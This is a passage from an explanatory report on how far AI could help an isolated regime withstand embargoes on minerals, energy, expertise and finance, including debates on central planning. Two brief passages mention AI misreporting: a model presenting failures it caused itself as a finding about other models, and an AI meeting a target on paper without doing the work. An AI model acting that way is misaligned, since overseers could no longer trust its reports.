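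In November 2025, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, China suspended the October rules and the gallium and germanium ban for a year. A year later it extended both suspensions by two months. The suspension of the October rules now runs until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and that of the ban until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The licences from April 2025 are still compulsory. China also still bans the sale of goods with both civilian and military uses to the American armed forces, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

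China has also restricted sales to particular customers. It stopped selling gallium to Japan for four months in early 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) reports that China shipped 6,000 kg of gallium to Japan in May but was still withholding germanium. By July it had restricted sales of rare earths and other metals to named European companies, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall, according to the market-data firm S&P Global.

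Prices outside China rose far above prices inside it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that by spring 2026 gallium and dysprosium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium nearly three times as much. According to S&P Global, the North American price of dysprosium averaged 4.4 times the Chinese price in 2025 and reached ten times the Chinese price, or $2,000 a kilogram, in April 2026.

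Magnet exports fell sharply in April and May 2025, and some carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere slowed production or shut plants for a time, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. As with other cheap but vital parts, the harm came from the shortage rather than the price, since tripling the price of rare earths adds only about 0.1% to the cost of a car. The IEA estimates that the October rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure counts the value of finished cars, electronics and other goods, so the real loss would be smaller wherever manufacturers found ways to keep producing.

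Other countries were slow to replace Chinese gallium. Producers outside China made about 9,000 kg in 2024 and the same in 2025, while China's output rose to 900,000 kg, according to Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*. Yet closed plants in Germany, Kazakhstan and three other countries could have made an estimated 100,000 kg a year, more than five times what American manufacturers use. Akimitsu thinks their owners have not reopened them because they fear Chinese producers would cut prices again. A regime under embargo would not have that worry and could order such a plant to run at a loss. A country that had never built one would first have to fit recovery equipment to an alumina or zinc works, which it might not have.

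Supplies of rare earths grew faster. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) reports that American output of refined compounds and metals rose from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 8,900 in 2025. American demand grew even more, so the country still imported about two thirds of what it used. Most of the new supply outside China is light rare earths, and analysts told S&P Global in January 2026 that they expected no notable new capacity for heavy ones, such as dysprosium, before 2027.

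These controls were also much weaker than an embargo. In the year China banned gallium sales to the United States, American imports of the metal more than doubled, to 25,000 kg. New production outside China could have supplied at most 9,000 kg of that. The rest must have come from old stocks, recycled factory scrap, or Chinese metal that arrived through other countries or after the ban ended.

The IEA concludes that no single country can build a secure rare-earth supply chain alone. That describes newcomers well, but China is a near exception. It does 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, 91% of the refining and 94% of magnet production. China took decades of trade to reach these shares, and in 2005 it made only about half of the world's magnets.

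### The war on Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, interrupted physical shipments on a much larger scale. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and a similar share of its liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, most of it bound for Asia. When the strait closed, the IEA's members released more oil from their emergency stocks in March than ever before. The IEA says this softened the shock, but a regime outside such an arrangement could draw only on its own stocks.

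Some of the effects reached industries that seem unrelated to oil. The Middle East supplies about a quarter of the world's sulphur, a by-product of oil and gas processing. Factories turn sulphur into sulphuric acid, which is needed to make fertiliser and to refine copper, nickel and rare earths. China curbed its exports of the acid in May, and some refiners came to spend more on acid than on energy. A country with its own ore, refineries and workers could therefore still produce no metal if it lacked acid.

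Helium mattered most to chipmakers. It comes from a few natural gas fields, and in 2025 Qatar produced 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres. The investment site The Oregon Group reports that Qatar's Ras Laffan plant stopped work on 2 March and that at least 14% of helium output was lost. Voronoi, a data-graphics site, reports a complete halt after Iranian missile strikes. Such a halt would have removed a third of world supply.

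China imports about 85% of its helium, and its high-tech firms reportedly faced serious shortages. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers had also bought much of their helium from Qatar. China produced about 3 million cubic metres in 2025 and planned to add about 7 million of yearly capacity. If the 2025 output met 15% of its needs, the new plants would raise the domestic share to about half.

Helium has no substitute for cooling below about −256°C. It is a tiny part of a chip's cost, so a chipmaker that can still trade will outbid people who want it for balloons. An isolated country could give chipmakers similar priority through rationing, but only if it had a supply of helium. The United States produces 81 million cubic metres a year and uses about 51 million, so an isolated American regime would have more than it needed, while an isolated Taiwanese or South Korean one would have almost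 none.

### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites a forecast that their share will reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. A regime could therefore keep its existing data centres running by slightly cutting other uses of electricity.

Expanding them takes longer. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two in 2008, and a new transmission line takes four to eight years. A regime that ignored objections and environmental reviews could spend less time on paperwork, but it would still need transformers, cables and turbines. Three companies, in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large gas turbines.

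How much fuel a country must import to power its data centres depends largely on how much it produces itself. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year from an efficient gas-fired plant uses about 1.5 billion cubic metres of gas. The United States, where gas is the largest source of electricity, can pipe that gas from domestic wells. A country without gas would have to import about 15 tanker loads a year.

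Taiwan is close to the other extreme, importing about 95% of its energy. It gets nearly half of its electricity from gas and has usually stored only enough gas for about 11 days. Its coal would last about a month longer. A regime there could keep its chip factories and data centres running for a while by cutting power to homes, but it could hold out against a full blockade for only weeks, whatever its AI could do.

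A fuel-importing country could prepare for an embargo by buying equipment that needs little or no fuel. Solar panels last 25 years or more, so a country that installed enough beforehand would have decades to learn to make replacements. It would need about five gigawatts of panels for each gigawatt of steady power, as well as batteries. Nuclear fuel is easy to store, since a one-gigawatt reactor uses only about 25 tonnes a year. But few countries can make it, and three countries do about 70% of the conversion and enrichment that turn mined uranium into fuel.

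### How long a stockpile would last

Recycling makes a stock last longer, as home production does. If old products supply a share $r$ of yearly use $u$, a stock $S$ lasts $S/[u(1-r)]$ years. At the end of 2025, American manufacturers held 3,400 kg of gallium and were using 19,000 kg a year. No one in the United States recovers gallium from discarded products, so $r$ is zero and the stock would last about 65 days. If the government limited use to the most important third, the stock would last a little over six months.

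A larger stockpile would be cheap. A ten-year supply of gallium for the United States would be 190 tonnes and cost about $110 million at 2025 import prices. The IEA estimates that all countries outside China could together hold a year's supply of imported magnet rare earths and magnets for about $200 million a year.

The difficulty is buying the material in time. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that China's licences require exporters to name a final user, which made it hard to rebuild stocks elsewhere. A country also has to stock gallium in a form it can use, because the metal is no use to a country that cannot turn it into wafers. In 2025 the United States spent about $15 million on imported gallium metal but $120 million on wafers made from a gallium compound.

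Using less helps more than recycling does at present. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan cut its use by 30%. With that cut and 5% recycling, a one-year stock would last about a year and a half. But the cut took Japan years, so a regime would have to start before its supplies stopped.

Fast growth undermines both stocks and recycling. If use grows at a rate $g$, a stock lasts

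$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gS}{u}\right)$$

years without recycling. If use doubles every two years, $g$ is about 0.35 and a ten-year stock is gone in 4.3 years. The same formula applies to ore in the ground. American reserves of rare earths would last 37 years at the 2025 rate of mining but less than eight if mining doubled every two years, although higher prices and new surveys would add to the reserves.

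Recycling can meet little of a fast-growing economy's demand for minerals, because scrap comes from goods made when the economy was smaller. If magnets last 12 years and the economy doubles every two, the magnets now wearing out were made when output was one sixty-fourth of today's. Recovering all their material would supply less than 2% of current needs. A regime could live largely on its own scrap if its economy stayed the same size, but it would then fall behind rivals that kept growing.

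### What cheap automated labour could change

Robots would help with simple but tedious work such as recycling. Recyclers recover less than 5% of worn-out rare-earth magnets, partly because many are small and buried inside motors and loudspeakers. Machines that could dismantle millions of old appliances cheaply would give a country a modest domestic supply of rare earths. Robots could also mine remote or dangerous deposits and build refineries around the clock.

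Mining itself would gain less, because it already uses few people. In 2025 the United States produced 51,000 tonnes of rare-earth concentrate, worth $240 million, with 670 mine and mill workers. If each worker cost $100,000 a year, free labour would save a little over a quarter of the product's value. That saving would not offset a halving of the ore grade. Opening mines faster might matter more, because a mine usually takes at least ten years to go from discovery to first production, including four or five years of construction.

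Refineries outside the leading country cost 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Robots would lower construction costs, but the higher running costs come mostly from ore, chemicals and energy. Robots can make these inputs cheaper only by first expanding the industries that produce them. For example, smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, regardless of labour costs.

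Equipment and experience are harder to get. Only one company outside China sells machines for a process that lets magnets withstand heat with less dysprosium, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. New refiners also lack data on how different ores behave during separation, and they can spend a long time adjusting a plant before its product is pure enough.

A country without iridium deposits would still have to get the metal from abroad, however much labour it had. Energy can sometimes make up for a missing resource. South Africa made motor fuel from coal, and a country with abundant power could make fuel from water and carbon dioxide, though at a much higher cost. A country short of both fuel and solar equipment would lack the energy to make such substitutes.

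### Food

Of 186 countries, only Guyana produced enough of all seven food groups to give its people a healthy diet, according to a 2025 study in *Nature Food* by Jonas Stehl and colleagues. The groups include vegetables, fish and starchy staples. China and Vietnam produced enough of six, while more than a third of countries produced enough of two or fewer. Six places, including Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen, did not produce enough of any.

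People can survive for a long time on grain, beans and oil, and a country that feeds much of its grain to animals can feed it to people instead. Grain also keeps for years. One person needs about 250 kg a year for basic calories, so a year's reserve for 20 million people would be 5 million tonnes. At $250 a tonne, that would cost around $1.25 billion, which a government with the money for large data centres could afford.

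Harvests also depend on imports. A country with plenty of power can make its own nitrogen fertiliser from air and, usually, natural gas. Potash and phosphate, however, come from mines, and Canada, Russia and Belarus produce most of the world's potash. Soil holds some of both, so if imports stopped, yields would decline over several seasons instead of collapsing at once.

Greenhouses and robots could help a rich desert state grow vegetables. After its neighbours closed their borders to it in 2017, Qatar flew in thousands of dairy cows and within about a year produced nearly all its own fresh milk. It still imported much of the cows' feed.

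## Could AI supply the expertise and planning that a closed economy lacks?

A country with enough ore, fuel and grain still needs people who can run its refineries and power grid, and a way to decide which factories get scarce inputs. Foreign specialists often supply the skills, and trade settles many of the decisions through prices. The AI systems of late 2026 can do much of foreign advisers' desk work, but they are dependable mainly where someone can check the result. Computers can also do the arithmetic of a national plan, but getting accurate figures is harder, and AI solves only part of that problem.

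### Losing foreign specialists

In July 1960 the Soviet Union recalled about 1,390 specialists from China and cancelled hundreds of contracts and joint projects. Factories stood half-finished, and Chinese engineers had to work out the missing steps themselves. Yet China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, after putting many of its best scientists on that one project.

When foreign experts leave, routine maintenance can suffer much sooner than a weapons programme, which can wait while domestic engineers learn. A fleet of helicopters needs mechanics every week. In 2021 the foreign contractors who serviced the Afghan air force's aircraft left along with the American troops. The American inspector general for Afghanistan reported that only 39% of the air force's Black Hawk helicopters were ready for use in June, about half the level of April and May.

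Foreign agencies also supply information. United Nations staff used to survey North Korea's crops. Their surveys gave outsiders, and perhaps some officials, a way to check the government's harvest figures. The last international UN staff left in March 2021.

### What AI agents can do

The most detailed figures on AI doing expert work come from the AI companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better models explain only part of the rise. They also chose tasks they thought suitable, so agents would probably do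 worse on tasks picked at random.

AI agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

Even a success rate below one half can save a specialist time. Suppose a task takes a specialist $h$ hours, an agent gets it right with probability $p$, and checking takes $c$ hours. If the specialist redoes every failed task, the average time per task is

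$$c + (1-p)h$$

This is less than $h$ whenever $c < ph$. For a three-hour task and a 46% success rate, delegation saves time if the check takes less than about 83 minutes. If the check takes half an hour, the average time per task falls to 2.1 hours, and the same specialists finish about 40% more work. A country with a few good engineers could therefore get more work out of them. A country with nobody who understood the task would get a wrong answer more than half the time and could not tell which answers were wrong.

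OpenAI's researchers seem to value help from AI agents highly. In a survey of 101, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to leading agents. But those interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

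Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An honest mistake like this would mislead a ministry that acted on the report.

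A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported tests of those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard. Epoch had already removed one simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Hong and colleagues expect it to remove more as models improve.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They expect models to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects. A dictator can override some of these limits, such as professional rules and public objections, but he cannot order a ministry to have good records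 or a hospital to trust a system that keeps failing.

The academic Ethan Mollick is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, as well as physical work and dealing with people, which are a large part of what foreign technicians do.

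Tests of professional work also provide little evidence of how well AI could run a government. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) describes 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, hardware and materials science. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues excluded government because they chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most.

### A power grid, a customs service and a chip plant

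How much a regime could hand over to AI depends on how quickly mistakes show up and how much harm they do before then. On a power grid, most mistakes show up immediately, because operators must match supply to demand second by second and the grid's frequency drifts when they fail. Software already does much of this work, and engineers can test new methods on old data and in simulations. A regime could use AI to forecast demand, schedule repairs and write control software without much foreign advice.

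Rare failures are more dangerous because there are few past examples to learn from. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power when excess voltage spread through the grid. European investigators had seen no earlier blackout of this kind and did not publish a factual account until October. France and Morocco helped Spain restart by sending electricity over cross-border lines. An isolated country would have to restart from its own plants, so it would be wise to keep experienced operators even if AI ran the grid on ordinary days.

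Much of a customs service's work is paperwork that AI can already read, such as invoices and cargo lists. Officials can measure the system's errors by opening a random sample of containers. It is harder to deal with the people involved who gain from wrong answers. Chalendar and colleagues (2023) studied the main port of Madagascar, where a computer was supposed to assign shipments to inspectors at random. Officials steered some shipments to chosen inspectors instead, costing about 3% of all taxes collected there. When an outside company took over the assignment, the manipulation soon returned in a new form. AI could make such schemes easier to spot, but the people who enter the data and open the containers could still cheat.

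A chip plant produces plenty of data, but feedback is slow because a wafer takes about three months to finish. The plant also relies on engineers from its equipment suppliers, many of whom work on site. In October 2022, new American rules led suppliers such as KLA and Lam Research to withdraw staff from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce and slowed its expansion, but it kept producing and later made more advanced chips. It had its own experienced engineers and could still buy some foreign parts and a growing range of Chinese tools. AI would help a plant like YMTC much more than a country starting its first plant, which would lack records for the AI to learn from and engineers who could judge its advice.

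### Governments that have handed work to AI

Most measured cases from 2025 and 2026 involve AI helping officials instead of replacing them. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 and reported saving 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial more closely and found no evidence that productivity had risen. Staff wrote summaries a little faster and better, but they did spreadsheet analysis more slowly and less well. Both trials used models that are now two years old.

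A narrower British project gave clearer results. Officials used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Reading the responses by hand would have taken far longer. But this task suits AI, because an expert can check a sample and a few misfiled comments do little harm.

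In a riskier use of AI, a member of the US government's cost-cutting team used it in early 2025 to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica reported that the program read only the opening pages of each contract. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. Officials said that staff reviewed its suggestions before cancelling anything.

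Albania has gone furthest in giving AI a formal government title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Three months later, prosecutors investigating alleged tender-rigging at the agency that built Diella had its two top officials placed under house arrest. The government has published no measurements of whether Diella made procurement cheaper or more honest.

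Human review of AI often works less well in practice than its rules intend. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems that governments use in areas such as surveillance and policing. It found that human oversight did little where users did not follow the rules for it. The study covers tools of control rather than ordinary administration, so its findings may not apply to a tax office. But a regime that expected its officials to catch AI's mistakes could easily have the same problem.

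None of these governments has shown that AI can run a whole department. But the cases suggest that a regime using AI could process its paperwork with far fewer clerks if it tolerated errors and kept enough capable people to find the serious ones.

### The argument over planning without prices

A country that trades can use world prices to judge what things are worth. If a factory can buy a bearing abroad for $40, nobody at home needs to decide how valuable a bearing is. When imports stop, the country has to choose whether its remaining bearings go to the arms plant or the tractor works. The regime could let firms bid for them or have officials decide.

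The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that officials running a whole economy could not rationally decide how to produce goods. Suppose a ministry can make a pump from 20 kg of bronze in three hours of machine time, or from 15 kg of steel in five hours. It cannot add kilograms to hours, so it needs prices to work out which pump is cheaper. Mises held that meaningful prices for machines and materials arise only when separate owners buy and sell them, so if the state owned them all, the ministry could not compare the costs.

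Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could imitate a market. A planning board would announce a price for each material, and managers would state how much they wanted to buy or sell at that price. The board would then correct its guess:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} + k(D - S)$$

Here $D$ is the quantity demanded, $S$ the quantity supplied, and $k$ sets the size of the correction. If steel costs 100 a tonne, and users want 12 million tonnes while mills offer 10 million, the board raises the price. If both figures are 11 million at a price of 110, the board stops there. Lange kept real markets for consumer goods and jobs.

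In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek moved the argument from calculation to information. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle this week or which supplier always delivers late. It changes constantly, and a summary sent to the capital loses most of it. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users cut back without needing to know why, each using knowledge that no statistician has collected.

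Shortly before his death in 1965, Lange wrote that computers had made his trial-and-error method unnecessary, because a planner could solve the equations in under a second. Later writers have renewed the claim as computers improved. *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), by Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, makes it most fully.

### Solving the equations

On the arithmetic alone, Lange turned out to be largely right. Suppose an economy makes 10 million products and each needs 100 others as inputs. If $d$ lists the goods people and the army are to receive, and $A$ lists the inputs each product uses, planners can find the total output $x$ by repeating one step:

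$$x_{n+1} = Ax_n + d$$

The first round adds the inputs needed for the final goods, the second adds the inputs needed for those inputs, and so on. If inputs make up half the value of each product, every round halves the remaining error, so 30 rounds reduce it to about a billionth of its original size. Each round takes a billion multiplications, and a good laptop could do all 30 in minutes.

But that calculation only shows what a given plan requires. To choose between bronze pumps and steel ones, or to allow for a shortage of lathes, planners can use linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed in 1939 while helping a plywood trust schedule its machines. It finds the plan that best meets a stated goal within fixed limits on materials and equipment. It also gives each scarce input a "shadow price", which is how much more of the goal one extra unit would achieve.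 If one more imported controller would let the country grow 50 more tonnes of grain, its shadow price is 50 tonnes. This answers part of Mises's objection, because the calculation itself produces the prices.

Choosing the best plan takes far more computing. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated in 2012 that a computer able to solve a 12-million-product plan in one second would need about a thousand years if the plan also had to distinguish a thousand combinations of place and date. This is because the work grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the problem's size. A regime could avoid most of that work by splitting the problem by region and accepting a plan that was good enough. Factories need a plan they can carry out, and few would notice if it was 3% short of the best.

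The regime must still set its own priorities. A planner has to know how many artillery shells are worth a tonne of grain, and no computer can calculate this from the data. Setting these priorities is easier for a dictator who mainly wants weapons and enough food than for a government trying to satisfy millions of different tastes.

### Getting true figures

AI helps more than earlier computers did with Hayek's problem of gathering local knowledge. Older planning systems needed figures in fixed categories. Planners can now use language models to extract information from repair logs, invoices and messages, and to question a foreman about why a production line stopped. Cameras and sensors can count stock without relying on workers' reports. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can put local knowledge into a form that a distant owner can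 collect and use. That weakens one of the main reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot.

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela disagree in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), arguing that much of the knowledge planners need does not exist until people trade. For example, nobody knows what a new kind of pump is worth until somebody risks money making it and others decide whether to buy it. More sensors would not help, because there is nothing yet for them to record.

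Both arguments seem right about different parts of an economy. An embargoed country that wants to keep producing fertiliser, rails and shells by known methods can measure much of what planners need to know, so central planning with AI could work tolerably well. Planning would be worse at identifying which new products and methods deserve investment. A regime that planned everything might therefore survive but fall behind, unless AI could run enough experiments to replace those of rival firms.

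Large companies provide some evidence that planning can work. Amazon and Walmart use software to distribute enormous quantities of goods across thousands of locations without an internal market to allocate them. But they buy and sell at market prices, and they soon lose money if their forecasts are wrong. A national plan has no such prices to correct it. Planners could look up world prices even under an embargo, but those would reflect scarcity abroad rather than at home.

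### Rewarding honest reports

Planners also need people to tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. The state took its share on the basis of the false reports, which helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Better computers would not have helped, because they would have processed the same false figures.

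Factory managers more often had a reason to understate what they could do, since a low target is easy to beat. Soviet planners tried to correct this in the 1970s with a bonus scheme that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1976. A manager reports $r$, the plant then makes $y$, and the bonus is

$$
B =
\begin{cases}
\beta r + \alpha(y-r) & \text{if } y \ge r\\
\beta r - \gamma(r-y) & \text{if } y < r
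\end{cases}
$$

with $\alpha < \beta < \gamma$. Take values of 1, 2 and 3, and a plant that can make 100 units. An honest report of 100 earns 200. A report of 80 earns 160 plus 20 for the extra output, or 180. A report of 120 earns 240 minus 60, also 180. Honesty pays best.

The scheme works only within a single year. If the ministry uses this year's report to demand more next year, a manager may give up some bonus now to get easier targets later. To prevent this, planners would have to promise not to use what they learned, and Soviet planners rarely kept such promises.

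AI changes this problem most if it replaces the managers. An AI system running a plant has no bonus to gain from a false report, and its makers could train it to report truthfully. If human managers stayed, planners could check their reports against electricity use, lorry movements and satellite pictures, which would make a large lie hard to sustain. But an AI system trained to meet a target may find a way to meet it on paper without doing the work, and GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment shows that a confident report can be wrong without any motive to deceive. If the same model ran every plant and also checked the reports, one blind spot could affect the whole country.

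As long as people supply the data, repression makes it less reliable. Sania and colleagues found that governments had used administrative records for law enforcement and political punishment. A farmer who expects the police to see the grain register has good reason to hide some of his grain.

### How much would a regime have to plan?

A country that closes its borders can still keep its domestic markets. Farmers, shops and small workshops could go on setting their own prices, and the regime would need to allocate only what the embargo had made scarce.

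The United States did something similar in the Second World War. At first it gave urgent orders a priority rating, but officials issued so many high ratings that they stopped meaning much. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan rationed three metals (steel, copper and aluminium) among the main government agencies. Since nearly every weapon needed at least one of them, rationing them let officials control most war production without planning every product. Businesses still bought and sold most other things, under price controls.

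An isolated regime's list would be longer, with items such as chips, bearings and catalysts, but AI could keep track of thousands of them. The regime could also auction part of its stock to home firms. From the bids, it would learn which firms could easily use something else. Firms would have little reason to tell this to an official who was handing out the parts free. A ruler who wanted more parts for the army could bid with tax revenue, and would then see what civilian output each purchase displaced.

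## What would a regime lose without foreign capital and payment systems?

If other governments froze a regime's reserves, stopped lending to it and shut its banks out of their payment systems, it would still have to pay for any chips, turbines or potash it needed from abroad. AI would help only if it made something foreigners wanted to buy, or reduced what the regime had to import.

### What foreign capital adds

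A country's output, $Y$, goes to private consumption $C$, government services $G$, investment $I$ and exports $X$. Some of this spending goes on imports, $M$, which the country did not produce, so they have to come off the total:

$$Y = C + G + I + X - M$$

Saving, $S$, is the output left after consumption and government services, or $Y - C - G$. Putting that into the first equation gives $S - I = X - M$. If both sides also include the interest, wages and gifts that cross the border, the right-hand side becomes the current account:

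$$S - I = CA$$

Suppose a country produces $1,000 billion of goods and services, consumes $800 billion and invests $250 billion. It saves only $200 billion, so it has a current account deficit of $50 billion, which foreigners cover by lending to it or buying its assets. If they stop, it has to consume or invest less. To keep investment at $250 billion, it would have to cut consumption by about 6%, which many rulers would accept.

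Outside money can sustain a trade deficit, as it has in Jordan. Daoud points out that Jordan's trade deficit has consistently been larger than Egypt's, yet Egypt has had two currency crises in recent years and Jordan has had none. He attributes the difference largely to aid. The United States alone has pledged Jordan $1.45 billion a year from 2023 to 2029, about 3% of Jordan's annual output.

The identity measures everything in money, so it doesn't show what kind of goods a country gives up. If people stop buying $50 billion of restaurant meals, that frees cooks and kitchens, not gas turbines. A country that made everything it needed could retrain the cooks or have robots build the turbines, but a country that imported its turbines would still need foreign currency to buy them.

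Each year, a country needs enough foreign currency to pay for its imports and its foreign debts, less what it earns from exports. An outcast regime can refuse to pay its debts, and if it also imports nothing, it needs no foreign currency. A regime can therefore do without foreign money only as far as it can do without imports. Foreign companies that build factories also bring technicians and methods, but those are imports too, even if the country isn't billed for them.

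### The currency cost of a data centre

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs nearly $40 billion to build and equip. Five gigawatts, the planned size of a campus in the United Arab Emirates, would cost about $200 billion. If 60% of this went on imports, mostly chips and memory, the regime would need $120 billion in foreign currency and could pay the other $80 billion in its own. The 60% share is an assumption, and it would be lower in the United States and higher in the Gulf.

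The two sums pose different problems. A government can always find $80 billion of its own money by taxing, borrowing or printing it, though if builders and steelworks are already busy, the spending will raise prices or draw them away from other projects. Robots that halved the cost of the domestic part would save $40 billion but no foreign currency. If domestic factories could supply half of the imported equipment, the foreign bill would fall to $60 billion, even if their products cost three times as much as the imports.

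The regime would also have to keep spending foreign currency on equipment because, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, AI hardware loses value quickly as better chips appear. Replacing the imported equipment every five years would cost $24 billion of foreign currency a year, just to keep the same five gigawatts up to date. Money may not be enough either, since a chip embargo would force the regime to buy through smugglers. If they charged 50% more, the original $120 billion would become $180 billion.

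### How a payment crosses a border

Suppose a power company wants to pay a South Korean firm $10 million for transformers. Its bank probably has no account with the seller's bank. Each bank uses a correspondent, a bank abroad that holds an account for it. For dollars, the correspondents are usually in New York. The buyer's correspondent takes $10 million out of the account of the buyer's bank and transfers it to the seller's correspondent, which adds it to the account of the seller's bank. The transfer between the two correspondents, called clearing, runs through CHIPS, a private network that offsets payments against one another, or through Fedwire, which belongs to the Federal Reserve.

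Banks need a reliable way to send each other payment instructions. Most use SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that connects more than 11,000 institutions. SWIFT carries messages but holds no money. A bank that loses access can still send instructions in other ways, but these are slower and more prone to error and fraud. A bank that loses its New York correspondent banks is worse off, because it cannot pay in dollars unless another bank does so on its behalf.

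Few banks will take that risk. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for moving dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Since then many banks have turned away even legal business with sanctioned countries, including payments for food and medicine, because the profit is small and the fine could be enormous.

The European Union had SWIFT disconnect a number of Iranian banks in 2012 and seven Russian ones in March 2022. At first it spared the Russian banks that handled most payments for gas, which Europe was still buying. The United States took a stronger measure in December 2023, when it threatened foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. During 2024 many Chinese and Turkish banks delayed or refused Russian payments, and Russian importers complained of waits of several weeks and middlemen's fees of several per cent. When someone was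 willing to sell the goods, exclusion mostly acted as an extra tax on imports and did not stop them.

Payments inside a country are much easier to protect. When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, their cards kept working in Russian shops because a national system had processed domestic transactions since 2015. AI that writes good software could help a regime build such a system quickly. The AI could write software for foreign payments just as easily, but foreign banks would still have to agree to use it.

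### Russia's frozen reserves

Central banks keep reserves partly to pay for imports when exports fall short. If a country has $60 billion in reserves, imports $10 billion of goods a month and exports $7 billion, its reserves last 20 months. If other governments freeze two thirds of them, the rest last less than seven months.

Russia had about $630 billion in reserves when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Western governments froze roughly half within days. Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026) puts the frozen central bank assets at about €260 billion ($300 billion), of which about €210 billion is in the European Union. (The returned assets in the headline belong to private investors.) Most of the European share is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for banks and investors. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion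 of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

Euroclear reinvests Russia's cash and earns interest on it. Interfax (2026) reports that this income rose from €0.8 billion in 2022 to €6.9 billion in 2024, then fell to €5 billion in 2025 as interest rates dropped. The European Commission has received about €8 billion of this income since 2024, mainly to support Ukraine, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (Mamaev, 2026, *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов*).

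European governments have not confiscated the assets themselves. In December 2025 Belgium persuaded the other EU members to raise €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets instead of using the Russian cash. Four governments reopened the question in August 2026 (The Brussels Times, *European Commission confirms frozen Russian assets still on the agenda*, 2026). In November, however, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine said that including the assets in talks on the next long-term budget would make agreement impossible, and the Commission proposed another loan, of €45 billion (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026). Euroclear has warned that the debate is making international investors doubt the rule of law in Europe, according to Vedomosti's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026). A government that holds other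 countries' money risks losing that business if it confiscates any of it, so a regime with reserves there has some hope of recovering them.

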